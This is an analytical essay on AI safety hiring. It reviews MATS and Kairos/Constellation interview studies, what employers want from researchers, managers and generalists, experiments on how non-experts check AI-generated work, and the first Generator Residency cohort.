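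In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Unlike the earlier round, this one also covered governance, though in fewer interviews, and MATS doesn't say how many. It calls the result "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study."

Readers therefore can't tell whether a finding comes from twenty people or two. MATS also picked the interviewees based on its own understanding of the field, and it has an interest in the answers. It trains the candidates these organisations hire, depends on several of the field's funders, and ended both reports by asking for donations. MATS concluded in the 2025 study that fellowships like its own play a "crucial role" in hiring.

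The group of people involved is also small. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that he had worked out how Coefficient Giving made its funding decisions and had formed MATS's mentor selection committee from the experts Coefficient consulted. Haimes called this a possible red flag. Kidd replied that MATS now chooses mentors without consulting Coefficient. Even so, the same experts may be shaping what the field funds, teaches and hires for.

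A reader of the 2024 study also objected that asking existing organisations how many original thinkers they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Interviews with employers can't reveal much about the skills needed to start new organisations.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In 2024, yams and colleagues sorted people into three types.

- **Connectors** link theory to experiments and come up with new lines of research. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on its OpenAI grant, is one of their examples.
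- **Iterators** run experiments quickly, learn from the results and run more. The main example is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of experimental projects.
- **Amplifiers** make other people more productive by managing staff and projects or by communicating their work. The study names none, but Kidd gives the example of Claire Short, a former MATS fellow who became a research manager there and founded a mentorship programme for women.

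Demand for the three types varied with the kind of organisation.

| Where the work takes place | Most wanted in 2024 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

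Small organisations usually had a founder with plenty of ideas and wanted people to test them. They were short of money, and the founders could generally manage people and projects themselves. At around 20 staff, founders could no longer do this and organisations needed someone to take it over. Several of those hiring had noticed that people with a strong research vision tended to be bad at compromise, so they looked for good collaborators with some familiarity with AI safety, since their existing leaders could supply the vision.

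The table can mislead about how much managers matter, because a team can need far more iterators than managers and still gain most from hiring another manager. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, objected that management was the most important job the team was trying to fill. yams replied that one manager lets a team take on five to ten more iterators. If the manager accounts for half of what those people produce, the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 iterators.

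The study is less clear about how technical an amplifier must be. yams and colleagues first define amplifiers as people who could be useful researchers, but later write that amplifiers usually hold non-technical jobs and often have "non-zero technical experience". They add that organisations often successfully hire amplifiers with little previous contact with AI safety. The first description implies that an amplifier needs something close to research skill, but the last would allow someone to start with no technical literacy.

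Kidd's account falls between the two, close to conversational literacy. He says amplifiers can read and understand papers but don't do the research. He compares them to technical programme managers in the software industry, who write little code but will "have a bad time" if they can't code at all. He distinguishes amplifiers from operations staff, who need less technical experience. He also knows good amplifiers without technical degrees, some of whom rely on a technical co-founder.

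### What had changed by late 2025

The 2024 table is now mainly of historical interest. Organisations still wanted iterators in late 2025, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Demand for amplifiers was growing, especially for people who could turn technical findings into policy.

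Organisations were mainly short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can take on only a few people, so organisations preferred candidates who needed little help. To judge candidates, they relied most on having worked with the person or on a recommendation from a colleague they trusted, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. These employers had the technical literacy to assess a candidate's papers themselves, but they still wanted someone they trusted to vouch for how the candidate worked.

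The forecasts deserve caution. The people interviewed in 2024 didn't agree about future needs, and when a reader asked how well that year's study had held up, MATS replied that nobody had formally checked, though the study's three types still seemed useful.

### The gap in governance skills

The 2025 interviewees said governance candidates most often lacked the combination of policy knowledge and direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulatory powers are available or how policy is made.

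Some of this is in textbooks, and an engineer could learn the main agencies in an afternoon. The interviewees also meant skills that are harder to write down, such as knowing when to raise an issue, building relationships across party lines and getting a decision through a bureaucracy. They said candidates couldn't learn these from reading alone and needed mentorships or internships in government.

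They also wanted people who could explain technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefs. Successful candidates could work with people who disagreed with them, settle for part of what they wanted and keep going through a frustrating process. Candidates without these skills struggled even if their analysis was strong.

MATS recommends placing governance fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which it considers far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. MATS is a research programme, so it has little reason to exaggerate a view that suggests a research project is poor preparation for the job.

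But hiring managers notice what their applicants lack. Programmes like MATS mostly train researchers, so an organisation that recruits from them will meet many people who understand models and few who have worked in government. If most of its applicants were former congressional aides, it might instead report that they lacked technical knowledge, such as how fine-tuning works. Technically trained applicants can use the finding to decide what to learn next, but it doesn't show that technical knowledge is less useful in these jobs.

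In reply to the same reader, MATS said that some governance jobs require both. There is demand for people who know how organisations work, have a grounding in AI safety and can turn a general idea into government action. They need technical knowledge, organisational judgement and the ability to explain ideas to non-technical people.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) gives some idea of how long it takes to learn enough about policy and AI. Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations for 80,000 Hours. The leaders found policy experience among the hardest things to hire for, though one to three years of it seemed to be enough. For jobs outside technical research, several said that a talented person could get enough background in AI from a fellowship or a course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. By these estimates,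 someone from government can learn enough about AI to be hired in less time than a researcher would need to learn how government works. Being employable is a low standard, though, and a recruit who has taken one course would probably still struggle to question a researcher about a paper.

### How much research managers need to understand

MATS gives each fellow a mentor, who supervises the research, and a research manager, who helps the fellow get it done. In *About my Job*, a former MATS research manager describes meeting each fellow for half an hour a week and spending about another hour on follow-up. In the meetings, they reviewed progress, planned experiments, set goals and worked out what to ask the mentor. The manager also read drafts, helped with job applications and noticed when somebody was unhappy.

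In a MATS recruitment post, Daniel Filan, then a senior research manager, explained the value of research management. Fellows estimated that it helped them get 18% more done, so a manager with six fellows would add about 108% of one fellow's work (6 × 18%). Filan thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the numbers could be taken at face value. They are based on the fellows' own guesses about how they would have done without help.

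The research managers who wrote the post say that being friendly and supportive isn't enough without "any technical background", because a manager has to give useful feedback. Many of them have advanced degrees in technical subjects. Filan has a doctorate in AI, and a colleague, Jeffrey Heninger, used to work on nuclear fusion.

*About my Job* describes the work of a MATS manager who had studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years managing technical products in finance. In this manager's experience, deep understanding of a fellow's research often wasn't necessary. A manager could discuss "The Project With Alice" in the abstract and still help the fellow decide what to do first, how to work with Alice and what was uncertain. MATS managers sometimes describe their strengths by dividing 15 points among the parts of the job. This manager gave six to managing people, four to supervising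 research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching.

The same writer warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can leave a fellow running experiments that won't show anything. A manager can suspect this when the fellow is vague about an experiment's purpose, but usually needs conversational literacy to be sure. The manager can raise the doubt with an attentive mentor, but if the mentor is busy, the manager may be the only other person who could catch the mistake.

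MATS's formal requirements are lower than the recruitment post suggests. MATS's advertisement *Research Manager* (2026) asks for a degree or equivalent experience in science, engineering or the social sciences, and familiarity with basic AI safety ideas. Applicants also need two to five years' experience in a mix of areas such as managing projects, people or research, and the research need not be technical. Machine-learning engineering is only "desirable". MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026) is stricter and requires at least two years in a technical industry. Kidd says most of the managers MATS has hired have academic experience and have worked in AI safety research or data science.

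### Why AI tools help senior engineers more

What the 2025 interviewees had seen suggests that non-specialists still need technical literacy, even if an AI model can explain a paper or check a calculation for them. Some teams at frontier AI companies now let AI agents write entire features of a program, and senior engineers got far more out of these agents than junior ones did. The senior engineers could tell when code was badly designed and send it back with corrections, while junior engineers often accepted it and somebody had to rewrite it later.

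MATS calls this the "automation paradox" because automation makes skilled judgement more valuable. The evidence is some managers' recollections of their staff, and even a junior engineer knows much more about code than a typical grantmaker or legislative aide. Several recent experiments more closely match the situation of non-specialists.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists the same AI agent and half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The instructions pointed out that the data contained no record of who had left. Without guidance, the agent makes up that record from the same information it later uses to make predictions. It might mark everyone who works long hours as having left, then "predict" departures from working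 hours. The resulting model appears more than 90% accurate, but that figure doesn't show whether it can predict real departures. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this fault.

| Result | People with more data-science expertise | People with less |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
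| Could explain what information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Realised that their model was circular | 2 people | Nobody |

The novices completed more of the task than the experts but understood their work less. Two designers submitted complete analyses and scored zero for understanding. Three of the eight experts also scored zero, after leaving most of the work to the agent. One of them had divided it among three sub-agents and ran out of time before checking the result. Expertise helped only those who used it to examine the agent's work, which took time. The people who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the rest.

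People who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results, but their results were no better. The study is small, all the participants worked for one company, and they rated their own expertise. They had 30 minutes for a task that job applicants normally get several days to do, so experts might have caught more with extra time.

### Checking technical work from a plain-language explanation

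A grantmaker is more likely to ask a model to explain an analysis than to produce one. Virk and Liu (2025) tested a similar use in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* by showing ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses of sales data, each explained in ordinary language. They had checked that the explanations matched the code, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

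Participants found real flaws, many of them technical, but no flaw was obvious enough for everyone to catch, and all ten missed some serious ones. Several of the flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. When Virk and Liu set out the AI's method in numbered steps for a new group, eight of nine noticed, but only four of nine did when each step also included alternative methods, perhaps because the extra technical detail distracted participants.

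The participants knew that one price isn't a range and that holidays affect sales, but they often failed to apply such knowledge once the subject looked technical, so their difficulty wasn't only a lack of statistical knowledge. The analyses came from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model much weaker than today's models. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, but readers who can't spot them still couldn't tell how often it makes them.

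People seem to rely on AI most where they are least able to check it. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, followed 15 researchers who used ChatGPT for a week or two in projects that crossed disciplines. Participants valued it most in their second field, where it introduced them to unfamiliar terms and background, and criticised it more in the field they knew well. Hayati and colleagues call this an "expertise paradox". They didn't independently measure the answers' accuracy, so the study shows where participants felt able to check the answers, but not how many errors they missed.

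In a test-taking experiment, *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) also found that experts tended to recognise and ignore what an AI assistant made up, while others often did not. Novices copied so much wording from the exam that their questions looked more expert than the experts' questions. A system that judged users by their questions could therefore give beginners short answers full of jargon. A non-specialist who pastes in a paragraph from a grant proposal may have the same problem, and would do better to tell the assistant how little they know.

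### When AI does close the gap

AI sometimes gives outsiders enough help to match specialists. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) had employees of a large British firm plan and carry out work from another occupation. AI helped people from related occupations more than people from distant ones, and helped more with planning than with doing the work. According to Fortune (2026), marketing specialists with AI wrote articles about as good as those of the web analysts whose job it was, but technology specialists with the same tools did not.

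In this case the technical people were too far from the work. A researcher who asks a model to write a briefing for a senator may have the same trouble as a lobbyist who asks one to review an experiment. AI tools could help both prepare, but the MATS interviewees' point about learning government from experience still applies to the researcher.

People can also use AI to become more literate, rather than to do the work for them. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students studied with or without AI and then took a test without it. Access to AI increased what students gained from a single session by about a quarter, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. But students with access were more likely to break the rules of the first test, which makes the immediate gain less certain.

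Other trials found the opposite. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it, and they hadn't finished significantly faster. The developers who delegated most to the AI scored lowest.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several such trials and finds a similar pattern in both the gains and the harms. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the students who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their advantage once they had to work alone. Across trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, the harm was greatest among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. A grantmaker who wants to understand evaluations should therefore probably ask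 a model to explain how one works, and try that explanation out on a researcher, before asking the model to judge a proposal. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

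## The shortage of generalists and the Generator Residency

The hiring managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted more people who could help researchers get things done. Kairos is a nonprofit that prepares people for careers in AI safety, and Constellation provides office space and training programmes in Berkeley. In April 2026, Topaz, Covarrubias and colleagues from the two organisations claimed in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the field was now shorter of generalists than of researchers. They count programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders as generalists. They argue that money and good ideas will go unused because too few people can turn them into working projects, though they don't say that a generalist does more good than a researcher.

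They were "fairly confident" of this after running training programmes for two years, trying to hire people themselves, and talking with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They don't say how they chose the leaders or how many agreed. Their main figures are as follows.

| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship programmes | About 20 | About 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | About 300 |
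| People already doing the work | A few thousand | A few hundred |
| Qualified applicants for an opening | Often dozens | Often 0–5, out of hundreds who apply |

The seven non-research programmes also serve journalists, startup founders, video makers and policy staff in Washington and Brussels, so few of their fellows are learning to manage a programme. Topaz and colleagues estimate that existing routes into fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for AI safety and connecting them with work) produce only five to ten hires a year.

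Even so, the fellowship figures don't show that generalists are scarcer than researchers, because in both columns the number of fellows is roughly proportional to the number of people already working. Perhaps the field should have far more generalists per researcher than it does now, but nobody has shown what the right ratio is, just as Green-Lowe's count couldn't show the right balance between researchers and advocates.

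The last row is better evidence, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants could have done the job after some training. According to a footnote, most of the non-research openings required more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory BlueDot course provides. To count as qualified, an applicant needed that knowledge, a strong commitment to the mission and general competence, and the figure shows that few people have all three.

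Pay is mixed evidence of a shortage. Employers who can't find enough staff usually offer more money, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that technical jobs still typically pay better than generalist ones. Kairos advertised $90,000–150,000 for a generalist in late 2025. Its 2026 range was $105,000–145,000, rising to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Nonprofits may hesitate to raise salaries because they don't want to attract people who care mainly about money.

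### Hard and soft operations

Topaz and colleagues divide operations into two kinds. "Hard" operations include finance, law and human resources, which an experienced professional can usually do well without prior knowledge of AI safety. Payroll, for example, works the same way at a safety organisation as at a charity for the blind. "Soft" operations include managing programmes, finding and placing talented people, and generalist roles. They think field context matters more than professional expertise in these jobs, because the person has to notice opportunities that a newcomer would miss.

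The speakers at *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an online panel in May 2026, fit this division. Joping Chai came to Apollo Research from outside the field, having worked for a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's civil service. Yordanos Asmare has a degree in English literature and spent more than a decade in recruiting and operations elsewhere before joining FAR.AI. Both work in people operations (similar to human resources). Helena Tran, who was to run a training programme at Constellation, had founded a university AI safety group. Three people are too few to prove the rule, but Asmare's career shows that someone without a technical degree can hold a senior job at a technical research organisation.

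*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes a similar distinction and adds that nearly every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field, while a large organisation can employ a finance specialist who never has to decide which research to support. Fieldbuilders need even more context, according to the review, because they often make strategic decisions and need knowledge they can't bring from another field or pick up in a reading group.

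Putting insiders in these jobs can also cause problems. Two professionals trying to enter AI safety carried out a separate interview study of how the field hires generalists. One participant described operations teams whose members had no operations background. These teams made decisions as researchers would, and others had to correct their work. Another participant had worked at a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to find out. One participant with a lot of hiring experience said that previous work at a nonprofit was the strongest sign of a good operations hire.

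### Whether context includes technical literacy

None of the three requirements for a soft operations job mentions how models work. Employers mostly ask for field context and commitment. Gen Stream, a new London programme for early-career generalists, likewise looks for competence, good judgement and thoughtfulness about the risks of advanced AI more than credentials. MATS, however, asks applicants with a policy background for "the technical literacy to engage with AI systems", along with writing skills and knowledge of government.

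Employers filling soft roles want someone with field context and their own view of what the field should do next. A recruiter can have plenty of field context without any technical literacy, but forming such a view requires at least basic technical literacy.

A programme manager with one place left might have to choose between an applicant who wants to test whether models can hide their reasoning and another who wants to make a model refuse more harmful requests. A manager with field context knows how many teams already work on each problem and whose references to trust. To judge whether the first applicant's experiment would add anything to earlier ones, the manager also needs conversational literacy, or help from a researcher who has it. The manager could follow a trusted researcher's opinion, as many people in the field do, but would then not be forming their own view of what matters.

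How much technical knowledge a generalist needs also depends on the project. Topaz and colleagues suggested that generalists could run a fund to help promising people visit AI safety offices, which takes only enough technical knowledge to recognise who is promising. They also suggested a fund to pay for independent researchers' compute. Whoever runs that fund has to estimate how much compute the researchers need and decide whether to have its own cluster of chips, so basic technical literacy and a few well-chosen questions would be a good start.

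A researcher who left work on language model robustness to help run the Cambridge AI Safety Hub makes a stronger case for technical training in a post about the move. They think an understanding of research is extremely valuable in fieldbuilding, programme management and similar jobs, and that few applicants have it. This is one person's experience, and they also recommend these jobs partly because they teach management skills that research doesn't.

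Commitment is a separate quality, though employers sometimes confuse it with context. In the interview study, some participants put commitment first because they thought context could come later. Others put professional skill first, reasoning that anyone willing to accept the pay and uncertainty probably cares already. In a second round of interviews by the same two professionals, five people on the hiring side described values questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as whether an applicant had attended its events or knew its vocabulary. An employer using these questions could reject a hospital manager who is terrified of AI and pass an ambitious graduate who learned the right answers in a weekend.

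### How long it takes to gain context

The estimate that a newcomer can learn enough about the field in weeks comes from the interview study and applied to senior professionals, who bring judgement and outside contacts that take years to develop. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person learned enough in weeks and made the organisation much more effective.

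The study was small. The interviewers approached about 20 organisations, held seven interviews, including a follow-up with one person, and received one written reply. They mostly heard from groups working on governance or fieldbuilding, not from technical laboratories. As generalists looking for work in the field, they also had reason to hope the answer was weeks, a bias they acknowledge.

Other people's estimates vary widely. The think tank employee in the table was replying to Topaz and colleagues. The last row describes the training of Weronika Zurek, who wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

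| Source | Time needed | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Several participants in the interview study | Weeks | Most generalist jobs, for a senior professional |
| An operations employee at a think tank | Two to three weeks | Managing people and programmes in an unfamiliar field |
| One of the authors of the April claim | Can take months, and newcomers often never get there | Core work at AI safety organisations |
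| *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* | Six months of full-time training with a mentor | Fieldbuilding |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how independently the person has to work. The author who estimated months said that a programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week, and that newcomers tend to get them wrong because they start with mistaken ideas about the field's priorities. The author accepted that larger organisations, where jobs are more specialised and decisions are shared, can use people with less context. A reader of the interview study, who had run AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, doubted that anyone could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who said otherwise had low standards.

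The answer affects whether an employer should take a chance on an outsider. Suppose a post will otherwise stay empty for six months, and a newcomer needs *t* months to learn the field before doing useful work. If the hire succeeds, the organisation gains 6 − *t* months of work over that period. If it fails, supervising and replacing the person costs the equivalent of two months' work. Hiring is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

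2 / (8 − *t*).

With these invented figures, an employer who expects learning to take one month should hire anyone with more than a 29% chance of success. The threshold rises to 40% if learning is expected to take three months, and to 67% if it is expected to take five. The formula leaves out the person's work after the first six months, which would strengthen the case for hiring, and any lasting damage from a bad strategic decision, which would weaken it.

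### Experienced people trying to get in

The second round of interviews included 18 experienced professionals and seven people who ran organisations or helped them hire. The professionals averaged 15 years of work in fields such as government, law, healthcare and technology. Thirteen called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Most of the professionals had volunteered after reading the first article, so people who moved into the field easily may be missing from the sample.

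One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including eight hours of written tests and a work trial. A senior product specialist was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. Seven applicants eventually felt unable to continue, and five turned to building their own projects.

The employers described a different problem. One received 670 applications for a single job, and recruiters met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their AI-written CVs. Some people with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate whose background looked less suitable did very well. CVs therefore seem to overstate some candidates' ability and understate others'.

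One hiring manager reported finding at least 20 people in a typical round who looked ready to advance. This is hard to reconcile with the April claim that openings often attract no more than five qualified applicants. The jobs may have been different, or that manager may have had a lower standard for the first stage. Some organisations may also see a shortage because they count context as a qualification, while others expect to teach it.

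A reader who had spent 12 years building organisations said employers had repeatedly rejected them at the first stage for "no prior AI safety background", even for jobs building infrastructure rather than doing research. Another, from public health, had heard several people in AI safety say that former government employees are too rigid. Both were unsuccessful applicants, who can't see who else applied. But supposed rigidity is a poor reason to reject someone whose job was responding to new diseases with too little information and money.

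An employer could test its hiring filters fairly cheaply. It could give a month of paid training to a few applicants it would normally reject only for lack of context, then have managers who don't know their backgrounds assess their work alongside that of ordinary hires. No one seems to have published a trial of this kind in AI safety.

### The first Generator cohort

In the same post, Topaz and colleagues announced the Generator Residency as a remedy. Kairos and Constellation run the three-month programme in Berkeley, which paid residents $6,000 a month and covered housing and travel. Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and proposing projects, then carry out those projects with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. The first cohort ran from June to August 2026, and the organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles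 within a year of the programme's end.

About 1,500 people applied and 27 took part, an acceptance rate of under 2%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many research fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants, so Generator was at least as selective as the programmes it was meant to balance. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026) describes frustration at the May panel, where people Generator had just rejected listened to speakers explain how urgently the field needed generalists. The organisers had limited places and may have turned away many unsuitable applicants. Even so, hundreds of others were eager to do the work, so the shortage is of generalists whom employers would accept.

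*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the residents' projects. The right-hand column below is an inference from those descriptions.

| Project | What residents worked on | Most important knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral Workshop | A three-day event for experienced professionals considering AI safety | Field context |
| People-management workshops | A course based on interviews with more than ten managers | Management |
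| Longitude DC Intensive | Eight days in Washington for 15 technical people interested in policy | Institutional knowledge |
| Talent Commons | A database of applicants for organisations to share | Field context and software skills |
| Help with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a report by the AI Futures Project | Proofreading, website testing and checking some of the modelling | Editing, and some technical literacy |
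| Model welfare tools | Software and experiments for studying what AI models report about themselves | Research skill |

The last project is research, so some of the people in this "generalist" programme were technically skilled, but most weren't using such skills. By a rough count, 18 of the 25 residents whose work the article describes were mainly recruiting, training or placing other people. One was organising a weekend to introduce 40 champion debaters to AI safety, and others were supporting university groups or hiring for new organisations. Recruiting can multiply a person's effect, but only if the people recruited later do something useful, and it would be circular if many of them became recruiters too.

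Some projects have lasted beyond the summer. In *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*, Kairos (2026) reports that several organisations are trying out Talent Commons and that Kairos has created a team to develop it. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* lists work the residents had no time for and directs readers to a new category of generalist projects in SPAR, Kairos's part-time research programme.

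Talent Commons could help good candidates rejected by one organisation find another. It might also spread one organisation's mistaken impression to all the others, much as several funders seem to have relied on the same few opinions about the Center for AI Policy. Kairos says candidates can see what their profiles contain, add to them and opt out.

Kairos calls the first cohort successful in an advertisement for someone to lead the next one, but it hasn't published how many residents found jobs. The organisers' own deadline is August 2027, so the missing figure isn't strong evidence that the residency failed. Kairos did count jobs for its earlier programmes. It had an AI agent search for former participants in full-time AI safety jobs, checked each result by hand and found about 80. MATS reports that 80% of fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety.

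A high placement rate alone wouldn't show that Generator works, because people who beat 1,500 applicants might have found jobs anyway. Comparing residents with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test. The organisers could also ask employers after six months whether the residents needed less help than other new staff, and whether any had made mistakes because they didn't understand the technology.

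### Who says there is a shortage

Kairos has an obvious interest in the claim because it runs programmes that find and train people. Coefficient Giving later gave it $50 million for two years, one of that funder's largest commitments to this sort of work. Kairos grew from three employees in January 2026 to 12 by the time it announced the grant, and aimed to reach 18 by the end of the year. Most of the ten jobs it was advertising were for the kind of people it says are scarce, so its growth adds to the shortage. One reader worried that Kairos was starting too many things at once and underestimating how hard it would be to tell which had succeeded.

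But Kairos could also have raised money by saying that researchers were scarcest, since it runs SPAR, which received 6,000 applications in its latest round. Coefficient itself has struggled to find grantmakers. In the interview study, someone who matches candidates with jobs said that about half of the roles they handled in a year were related to operations. But the head of a small research organisation said that hiring for operations wasn't a serious problem there, and had recently filled a post through a personal recommendation.

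Critics also question the claim in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety, apart from organisers in the effective altruism movement. Zurek replied to one reader that such people exist but are hard to find, because no community brings them together across causes and their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. A second commenter still found the claim "astounding". The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is about 130 years old and has about four million members, and labour, religious and voter registration movements have also trained organisers for decades.

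The second commenter makes the stronger case, since unions and environmental groups are easy to find and their staff are on LinkedIn. But their experience may only partly transfer. A union organiser persuades large numbers of workers to join and stay, while an AI safety fieldbuilder often chooses a few dozen people from thousands and helps them find specialised jobs. The organiser's skills seem directly useful for a university group or a public campaign, and a colleague could supply the technical facts.

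### What nobody has measured

For her 2026 review, Zurek collected every post and document she could find from about three years and conducted five interviews with senior operations staff. The review is the fullest public account of hiring in the field, but it can't independently confirm the April claim, because it relies on that claim for several of its conclusions about generalists and Topaz commented on a draft. In Goldman's terms, a second endorsement that repeats the first adds little. Zurek had been in the field for four months, and she warns that most of the information comes from a few prolific sources, especially MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.

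The review lists figures that somebody should publish:

- what policy and governance organisations need, on which there is "close to zero information" in public
- what funders other than Coefficient need
- whether programmes for new founders struggle to find good candidates
- how many capable leaders enter the field, and how people who aren't researchers come to run organisations
- how AI's own progress will change which skills employers want
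- how many people work full-time on AI safety, including those who do no research

The last gap makes every claim about proportions uncertain. Abramovitch estimated about 1,400 full-time workers in total, while Topaz and colleagues estimated a few thousand researchers alone, though the two estimates may cover different groups. Until someone publishes a count with clear definitions, it will be difficult to tell how many generalists the field has, let alone how many more it needs.
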